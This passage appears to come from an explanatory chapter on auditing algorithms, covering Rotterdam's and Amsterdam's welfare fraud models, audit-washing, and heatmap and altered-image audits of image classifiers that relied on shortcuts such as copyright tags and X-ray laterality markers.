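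Wilson and colleagues make a similar case for paid, cooperative audits, arguing that few people could afford to do the work if the public trusted only unpaid auditors. They also argue that auditors should insist on clear criteria from the company in advance, and that their own audit succeeded largely because pymetrics had already documented practices that outsiders could check.

Critics reply that companies can use audits to gain trust without exposing their systems to serious scrutiny, a practice they call "audit-washing". Hartmann and colleagues see this risk whenever a company hires its own auditor, since an auditor who wants more work has a reason to please the client. Zaccour and colleagues describe a less obvious form, in which a company takes credit for openness but hands over poor data that obscure the disparities. In their simulated audits, common privacy protections, such as removing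 or altering details in individual records, could greatly increase the errors in auditors' estimates.

The charge only partly fits the 2020 audit. The auditors published their contract and budget, kept their tests secret from the company, and listed what they had left out. But the contract let pymetrics use the university's name and logo in a press release about the project, so the company could benefit from the audit before anyone knew the result.

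The charge fits Local Law 144 better. An employer can meet the audit requirement with one pooled ratio from a vendor's records, then tell applicants that an independent auditor has examined its software for bias. Separate figures for each job would make this harder, and auditors could calculate them without more access to the model if the records identified the job. But small employers would often have too few applicants for a reliable figure.

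A minimal audit counts as a first step only if further inspection follows. pymetrics voluntarily opened its records to Bommasani and colleagues, who found what the earlier audit could not. They worry that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

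## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model: auditing with the model file

Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score between 0 and 1, and each year the city typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly going through their laundry and counting toothbrushes. A person could lose part or all of their benefit over a small error.

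Journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model file, which they could run themselves, and published their findings in March 2023. They could change only a person's age in the input and see how the score changed, which the researchers who studied COMPAS could not do.

### How the journalists got the file

The journalists made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam gave them more access than any other of the dozens of cities they contacted. The city first sent the model's training code, a list of inputs ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, after months of negotiation, it agreed to hand over the trained model too.

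The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of histograms, charts showing how many people had each value of each input. When the journalists looked at the page's source code, they found rows of the training data behind the charts. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked the journalists to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists decided to keep the data until publication, relying on exemptions for journalism in European law. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

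The journalists now had white-box access to the model and a good deal of outside-the-box access. But the rows did not include the labels, which record whether the city had found a violation in each case, and the city would not provide them.

### How boosted trees add up

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a person. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, that holds a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Here are two invented trees:

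| Tree | Answers | Number added |
|---|---|---|
| First | Under 35 | +0.5 |
| First | 35 or over | −0.3 |
| Second | No children | −0.1 |
| Second | Children, no money problems | 0.0 |
| Second | Children and money problems | +0.4 |

A 30-year-old mother with money problems has a total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which the formula from the loan model turns into a risk score of 0.71. If she had no children, her total would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and her score would be 0.60.

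Having children adds 0.5 to the total for someone with money problems but only 0.1 for someone without them. In the loan model, by contrast, an extra year at the same address always added 0.3. An auditor of boosted trees therefore has to measure an input's effect across many different people.

The training program builds the trees one at a time. The first tree separates past cases with violations from those without as well as it can, and the program then calculates the error left in each case. If the city had found a violation by the 30-year-old mother, the right answer for her would be 1, and the first tree's 0.62 would leave an error of 0.38. The second tree groups people with similar errors and adjusts their totals, the third does the same with the errors that remain, and so on.

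The real model has 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, and 315 inputs. These include age, gender, neighbourhood, roughly 20 facts about language, and caseworkers' judgements, such as comments on a person's appearance. An auditor could print every tree and still not know how being a woman affects the score, because questions about gender may appear in many trees, after different earlier questions.

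### What the model learned from

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city government's report on the 2017 version of its fraud model, defines the training target as any investigation that ended with the city stopping or adjusting a benefit or reclaiming money. The developers chose this target because their records could not always show intent, so an honest mistake on a form counted the same as deliberate fraud.

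The developers' first dataset had a less obvious fault. It contained records extracted after the investigations, and an early model linked living outside Rotterdam, for example in Breda or Suriname, with unusually frequent rule-breaking. Investigators had most likely discovered where these people really lived and then corrected their addresses. The developers fixed the problem by reconstructing what the city had known before each investigation. An auditor with only the model file could easily miss such a fault, because the trees don't show when an address was entered.

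Figures from Braun and colleagues imply that the version used in 2020 and 2021 was trained on about 12,700 people, all of whom the city had already investigated. About half had a violation on record, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the training set were under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important input, nearly three times as important as the next.

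### Changing one input

The journalists ran two kinds of test on all 315 inputs. Rotterdam's code classed the top tenth of scores as high risk, so the journalists used the same threshold and counted anyone above it as flagged.

The simpler test compared groups as they appeared in the training data. If the model flagged more than 10% of a group, that group was over-represented. The test shows which groups get high scores but not why. For example, women might score higher than men because the women in the data are younger.

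For the second test, the journalists made two copies of the whole dataset. They made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, left every other input alone, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores must come from gender. (Auditors of image classifiers do something similar when they alter one part of a picture.) In symbols, with d = 1 for a flagged person, G for the group and C for all other characteristics, the model passes if

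P(d = 1 | G = 1, C) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C)

The model failed the test for gender. With everything else held fixed, it was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. The average gap in scores was almost 0.02, about twice the gap between the actual men and women in the data. Other differences between the two groups, perhaps in their knowledge of Dutch, had partly hidden the effect of gender.

The pattern was the opposite for parents. The model flagged them at about 1.7 times the expected rate in the simple comparison, but only 1.09 times when the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else. Most of the disparity therefore came from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

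The average score varied with age from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher. When the journalists set all the inputs on Dutch proficiency to "poor" for everyone, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set them all to "strong". The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has said that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin, which gave the journalists a legal criterion for judging this result.

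The journalists also tested the combined effect of several characteristics. They gave everyone in one copy of the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, and everyone in another copy those of a single Dutch man. The model flagged more than 26% of people in the first copy, over five times the share in the second.

### People who could not exist

Changing one input can produce an impossible person. Suppose an auditor takes a 58-year-old who has received benefits for 30 years and changes only the age, to 25. The trees will still return a score, but the training data included nobody like that, so the auditor can learn little from the score about how the model treats real 25-year-olds.

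Some contradictions between inputs are easy to find. One input recorded whether a person was a parent and another counted their children, so the journalists changed both together. Nine inputs recorded the district where someone lived, and only one of them could be "yes". The journalists found more than 130 rules about which input values could occur together by reading the city's code and inspecting the data. Auditors with only the model file would have had to guess most of these rules.

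Other combinations, such as a person over 60 with a young child, are unlikely but possible, and no rule excludes them. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered people may have been unlikely in this way. They also repeated every test on an artificial dataset with similar statistics, because running the model on its own training data could have biased the results. The results were mostly similar, although the simple comparison for gender changed direction, with the model flagging slightly more men than women. The repeated tests could not rule out an effect from unlikely people, because the journalists altered the artificial people in the same way. The artificial people also resembled those in the same unrepresentative training set.

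Holding everything else fixed can also understate an effect. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not met the Dutch language requirement would take longer to find a job, and the model used that judgement as an input too. A test that changes only the language requirement leaves that judgement unchanged, so it misses part of how poor Dutch affects a real person's score.

### How well the scores predicted violations

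Rotterdam had tested its 2017 version by having staff investigate 151 people chosen at random from the thousand highest scores and 101 chosen at random from all recipients, without knowing which group each person was in. They stopped a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-score cases and 30.7% of the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the model worked. Staff stopped benefits altogether in 22.5% of the high-score cases and 8.9% of the others, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

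Two other details in the report on the trial should have worried the city. Before the trial began, 8% of the high scorers on the selection list had left welfare for work or study, compared with 3% of the random group, so the model may have been partly predicting who was about to find a job. The city had also investigated all 151 high scorers before, compared with 31% of the random group, so a past investigation may have made another one more likely.

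According to the city's internal documents, the later version of the model was 50% better than random selection. If that held for all recipients, 100 investigations would find about 32 violations instead of 21, and 68 people would be investigated needlessly. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell reviewed a graph comparing the share of violators the model caught with the share of other people it wrongly flagged, and called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but 11 more violations per 100 investigations is a small gain for a system that used 315 facts about each person.

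### Why the model could not show whether past investigations were fair

The journalists could measure how much the model raised women's scores, but not whether women had broken the rules more often. Suppose 21% of men and 21% of women have broken the rules. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 210 violations, but it investigates women only after a tip from a neighbour and finds 500 violations among 1,000. A model trained on these 2,000 cases will give women higher scores. The training program would build the same trees if women actually broke the rules more than twice as often as men.

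Rotterdam's training data mixed people chosen at random with people reported in anonymous tips and people from "theme" investigations, which could cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. To separate real differences from the effects of selection, the journalists would have needed the missing labels and a record of how the city had selected each person. They could then have compared violation rates among only the randomly selected people. Even that comparison would assume that investigators had judged everyone by the same standard.

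### The city's response

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and it now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city had given the journalists "maximum insight" partly to learn from them. But it would not share details of the replacement model it was developing.

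The source code included a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. An auditor who read only the code might have concluded that Rotterdam ran this check.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned about the model in 2021. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that the people affected could not see what part the algorithm played in their selection. It also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, which the city had done too little to prevent. The city accepted all six recommendations. The journalists' tests later showed how large the effect of language was. The *Re-examining benefit recipients* entry in the government's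 Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use since early 2022, a year before the journalists published.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to take over from caseworkers the job of screening new welfare applications and sending suspicious ones to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in 2025.

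Amsterdam took many precautions that Rotterdam had not. Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which also adds up small trees, but each tree usually uses only one input, so anyone can plot that input's total effect as a curve. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, who both approved, but a council representing welfare recipients did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, then called for an end to the project, arguing that profiling everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

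Besides the code and several versions of the model, the city also gave reporters results based on real outcomes, which Rotterdam had withheld. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required trust, since the city could have sent false numbers. It saw no sign of that, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

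With outcomes, the reporters could compare errors. The table shows results for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | Dutch applicants (%) | Non-Dutch applicants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

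Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants did worse on the last, a conflict similar to the one over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the second measure as its criterion because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 past Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases had needed investigation. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50. The other 60 Western cases count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, which also gives 50 per group, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome. After the city retrained the model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.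 But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not been checking for it.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the retrained model, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

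The model probably led to too many investigations because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data, and chance may also have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 3.3 percentage points, or about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

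Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a model that showed such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

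Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had tested their decisions while developing Smart Check and found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that returning to a biased process was "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

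## Image classifiers that used the wrong cue: heatmaps and altered images

The journalists who audited Rotterdam's model could change a person's age because age was one of its inputs. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, and no single pixel stands for anything an auditor would want to change. Before altering a picture, the auditor has to find out which parts of it matter. The usual tool is a heatmap, an image that shows how much each part of an input contributed, by some estimate, to one decision. (Pictures of what a network responds to in general are a different tool.)

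*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps to examine a classifier that was good at identifying photographs of horses. The heatmaps showed that it relied partly on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

### A tag in the corner

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 pictures showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on the benchmark's categories. The other used an older technique, Fisher vectors, which summarises the small patterns in a picture and in several parts of it, such as the lower left quarter, and then computes a weighted sum of those summaries.

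The older classifier had an average precision of 80.45 on horses, and the network had 81.60. A classifier that ranked every photograph of a horse above every photograph without one would score 100. The two classifiers look about equally good on these scores alone.

The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, all from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag. It was as common in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so a classifier that relied on it did better on the test. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

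Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a horse photograph, and the older classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Erasing the tag made almost no difference to the network. They think the network was less vulnerable because it had already learned from ImageNet what many animals look like, including zebras and chestnut horses.

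The older classifier had also learned to recognise boats mainly by the water in the lower half of the picture. It labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Dividing a decision among the pixels

The method behind these heatmaps, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards to the pixels. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum, and an input's contribution to it is the input's value times its weight. The method assigns the unit a certain amount of relevance and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

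relevance of an input = (its contribution / sum of all contributions) × relevance of the unit

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 4. Its first input has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. The second has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. The first input receives 6/8 of the relevance, which is 3, and the second receives 2/8, which is 1.

An input that feeds several units receives a share of each one's relevance, and these shares add up to the input's relevance. The program repeats this division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic version loses no relevance, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score. The auditor needs white-box access because the method uses every weight and activation.

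Negative contributions can give the inputs much larger relevance values than the unit itself has. If the second weight were −1, the contributions would be 6 and −4, with a sum of 2. The inputs would receive 12 and −8, which still add up to the unit's relevance of 4. The closer the sum is to zero, the larger these numbers become. Researchers therefore use modified rules. One adds a small amount to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Another divides the relevance among the positive contributions only, which here gives 4 and 0. A heatmap depends on the auditor's choice of rule as well as on the classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different models and layers.

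### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

An auditor who looks at only a few heatmaps can easily miss a cue. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, three chosen at random will include no tag about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With 20 photographs the chance falls to about 1%.

To avoid studying thousands of heatmaps one by one, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, a procedure that sorts them into groups. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 squares and links it to the few others that resemble it most. It then identifies groups of heatmaps that have many links to each other and few to the rest.

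The procedure estimates the number of groups from the matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each heatmap has. L has a set of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues. If the heatmaps form k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the procedure counts the eigenvalues close to zero that come before a jump.

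The older classifier's horse heatmaps formed four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted the wooden hurdles found at riding competitions, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the photographs instead of the heatmaps, the groups reflected scenery and colour, and the tag did not stand out.

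The procedure also exposed a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. When they filled the borders differently, the network's output changed considerably.

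### X-rays from two sources

When a medical image classifier uses the wrong cue, the mistake can affect patients. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such networks relied largely on differences between the sources of the X-rays.

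Many of the teams had taken their COVID-positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so anything that identified the source also identified the disease. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt one such dataset. Its positive images came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online material, and its negative images from a single American hospital. They also built a second dataset from two Spanish collections that covered the same region, and expected this dataset to have less of a problem.

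They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are from DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which includes this study.

| Training data | Positive images | Negative images | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
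|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 408 | 112,120 | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 1,596 | 96,270 | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing on images from outside sources. Nine other network designs, including three from earlier COVID-19 papers, also did much worse on outside images. The Spanish images might simply have been harder to classify, because X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish positives included people whose lungs looked normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

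The researchers could not tell from the fall in accuracy what the networks were using, so they made heatmaps. Their method, Expected Gradients, gradually blends a reference X-ray into the patient's X-ray. At each step, it multiplies the difference between the two X-rays at each pixel by the gradient for that pixel, and it averages the results over many reference images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the edges of the picture or the laterality markers, the letters that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed by source.

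The researchers also trained other networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a doctor might expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. Because the networks learned from the images and not from the classifier, their changes show which cues were available, though a classifier might not use all of them.

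The researchers tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to just under 50%. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other parts of that image were enough for a positive result. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative patient's score more.

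They did a similar test with shoulders, which tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the estimate from about 0.001% to 0.8%. This is a large relative increase, but the model would still have classified the patient as negative. Both tests showed the same pattern in a random sample of X-rays.

### Removing one shortcut among many

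To remove the markers, DeGrave and colleagues cropped every X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the networks, but they did no better on outside images. The networks had probably switched to other differences, such as the patient's position or the texture of the image.

It helped more to use better data, from a third dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. Although this dataset had only about a twentieth as many images as the second, the AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The AUC on new images from the same hospitals was 0.79, so the network's own test results were no longer misleading. The researchers compared heatmaps for 21 randomly chosen X-rays and judged that 19 showed less reliance on shortcuts, although some shortcuts remained.

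Testing a classifier at another hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Men made up a larger share of the positive patients in both of the original datasets, and the researchers showed that the same kind of network could learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. A classifier that gave men higher scores would have gained accuracy on both datasets without detecting any disease.

Several of the earlier teams had checked their networks with heatmaps and reported no problem, but each had shown them for only one to three X-rays. A heatmap can also mislead when it highlights the right area. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which relevance propagation highlighted areas of the lung that radiologists also considered important. Results still differed between internal and outside images, which the researchers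 saw as a sign of bias in their data.

Auditors with outside-the-box access can look for shortcuts in the training data before anyone trains a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the shortcut exists. The paper reports both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcuts such as text and patient position as a major reason why few X-ray models are fit for use, and offers free software to find them in large datasets.

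### Altering a picture until the decision changes

Heatmaps are less useful for photographs of skin. If a heatmap highlights a mole, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier responded to the mole's colour, outline or pigment pattern, because all of these are in the same place. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used altered images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it.

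Getting hold of the classifiers took some work, as DeGrave describes. The developers of several other systems refused to share their weights.

| Classifier | What it is | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of a well-known academic classifier | Other researchers had already rebuilt it from the original training data |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier; a later version has approval for use in Europe | The developers had published the weights |
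| Scanoma | Phone app | Extracted the model file from the Android app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Extracted the model file from the Android app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Version of a competition winner | Trained a smaller version, with 3 networks instead of 90 |

The two apps are an unusual case of white-box access without the company's help. A model that runs on a customer's phone has to be stored there, so anyone who can unpack the app can examine it. The researchers compared their copies with the originals on 1,000 images. For Scanoma, the two sets of outputs had a correlation of 0.99.

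The researchers then trained ten generators, which are networks that alter pictures, with one for each combination of classifier and image collection. From each picture, a generator produced one version that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Training rewarded versions that stayed close to the original, looked realistic and received the intended label. The researchers modified an existing method so that the generators would avoid changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. One collection had 20,260 pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and the other had 889 ordinary photographs.

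The researchers discarded pairs that did not change the classifier's decision or had obvious flaws. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw.

Darker pigment in the mole was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and they usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as doctors do. The exception was ModelDerm, which treated darker pigment as a sign that the mole was harmless in dermatoscope pictures, a type of image it had never trained on. The dermatologists disagreed with it there more often than chance would predict. Other common differences, such as more colours or an irregular pigment network, also matched medical practice.

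The classifiers also responded to the skin around the mole. Brown spots there made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. Hair usually made them less likely to predict melanoma in the dermatoscope pictures. Pinker skin affected most of the classifiers, but in different directions. The pinkness often looked like a tint over the whole picture, which suggests that lighting or camera settings caused it.

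The researchers also tested the tint without a generator, by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures by calculation and running them through the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker pictures as more benign, by as much as 0.17 on average, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant, consistent with the results from the altered pairs. Someone who photographed a mole with Scanoma under a pinkish lamp could therefore get a false alarm.

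The researchers had no reliable way to change hair or pigment patterns alone, so the evidence for those cues comes only from the generated image pairs. Each pair could differ in several ways at once, and the method doesn't show how those changes interact. The generators may also have been poor at making some changes, such as enlarging a mole. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an effect but not on how often it occurred, so small differences in frequency mean little.

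The audit did not settle whether the classifiers treat people with darker skin differently. In some pairs, especially for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, the malignant version had darker skin around the mole. The difference could reflect skin tone or dim lighting. When the researchers changed the brightness to try to separate the two, the result depended on how they changed it.

This kind of audit works only if the altered pictures look real enough for doctors to judge. A 2026 study of medical education, *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, includes a test of whether medical students and doctors can tell such pictures from real X-rays. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford's AI institute, the audit method could also be used in radiology and pathology. It would still need a new generator for each classifier and many hours of specialists' time.

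### Heatmaps of a network that has learned nothing

Researchers had begun to question heatmaps well before these medical audits. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each step they remade the heatmaps and compared them with the originals.

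| Heatmap method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The heatmap changed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer | The heatmap changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | No change |
| Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods above | No change |
| Gradient × input, and the related integrated gradients | The object was still visible, but positive and negative values no longer matched the original |

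In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. The network did no better than guessing on new images. For a picture of a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, much as it might for a network trained on the correct labels. They also showed that a simple edge-finding program, which needs no training, produces pictures very similar to some heatmaps.

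Gradient × input gives these results because it multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If a black pixel has a value of 0, a white pixel has a value of 1, and both have a gradient of 0.2, the black pixel gets 0 and the white one gets 0.2. Random weights would change the gradients, but every black pixel would still get 0. A white shape on a black background therefore remains visible whatever the network has learned.

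The X-ray audit used Expected Gradients, an extension of integrated gradients. DeGrave and colleagues preferred this family of methods because it has mathematical guarantees about which pixels receive importance. But like integrated gradients, Expected Gradients multiplies by a difference in pixel values. Laterality markers are often bright letters on a dark background, so they might stand out in a heatmap partly because they are bright. The marker swap is therefore much better evidence than the heatmaps.

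Adebayo and colleagues also cite a proof that one form of relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient × input in a common type of network without constant terms. The horse heatmaps came from a different kind of classifier and a mixture of rules, so the test results don't directly apply to them. The heatmaps are only part of the evidence about the tag, because the researchers also altered images by removing the tag and adding it.

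### Looking for a cue nobody suspects

A heatmap can depend on a model's weights and still fail to help an auditor. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted false cues in training images so that they knew which models relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for: heatmaps, a method that measures a model's response to a concept chosen by the user, and one that lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

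None of the three was effective when the auditor didn't already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A tag has a definite place in the picture, so a bright spot there draws an auditor's attention. Blur affects a whole region, and a heatmap that highlights the region doesn't show that the model is responding to its sharpness. The heatmaps also appeared to show that a model relied on a false cue when it did not.

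The last result is more difficult for auditors, because if even a sound model can produce suspicious-looking heatmaps, such a heatmap alone does not justify a finding against a company.

### Replies from defenders

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the random-weights test is unfair because its results depend on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a heatmap method has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers built pictures with two objects and trained networks to identify only one of them. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced heatmaps that looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this version of the test after failing the original.

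This is a good reason not to dismiss a method because of one failed test, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports a narrower defence, because every method in its experiments that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. The results also depended on how the researchers chose the random numbers, which is another reason to treat the test as a rough check.

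*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be useful even when the auditor doesn't know the cue in advance. It compares explanations from models that rely on a false cue with those from models that don't, and tests whether the two sets differ. A difference can show that the explanations contain some information about the cue. But an auditor of a finished product rarely has a second version known to be free of the cue, and would still have to recognise what the difference meant.

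Developers now use the random-weights test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier designed to show how much each patch of the picture contributes. Randomising the weights changed the heatmaps greatly, and the researchers concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. But the test shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights in some way, and they could still highlight the wrong regions.

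### From a suspicious heatmap to a finding

A heatmap can suggest which cue a classifier relies on, but to show that the cue affects decisions, an auditor has to change it and keep the rest of the picture the same. Suppose the suspected cue is a tag in the corner of horse photographs. The auditor pastes the tag onto 200 photographs without horses, and the classifier now labels 130 of them "horse". When the auditor instead pastes a random patch of the same size in the same corner, only 4 change to "horse". The tag therefore adds about 63 percentage points more "horse" labels than the patch does, which shows that the effect doesn't come from simply covering the corner.

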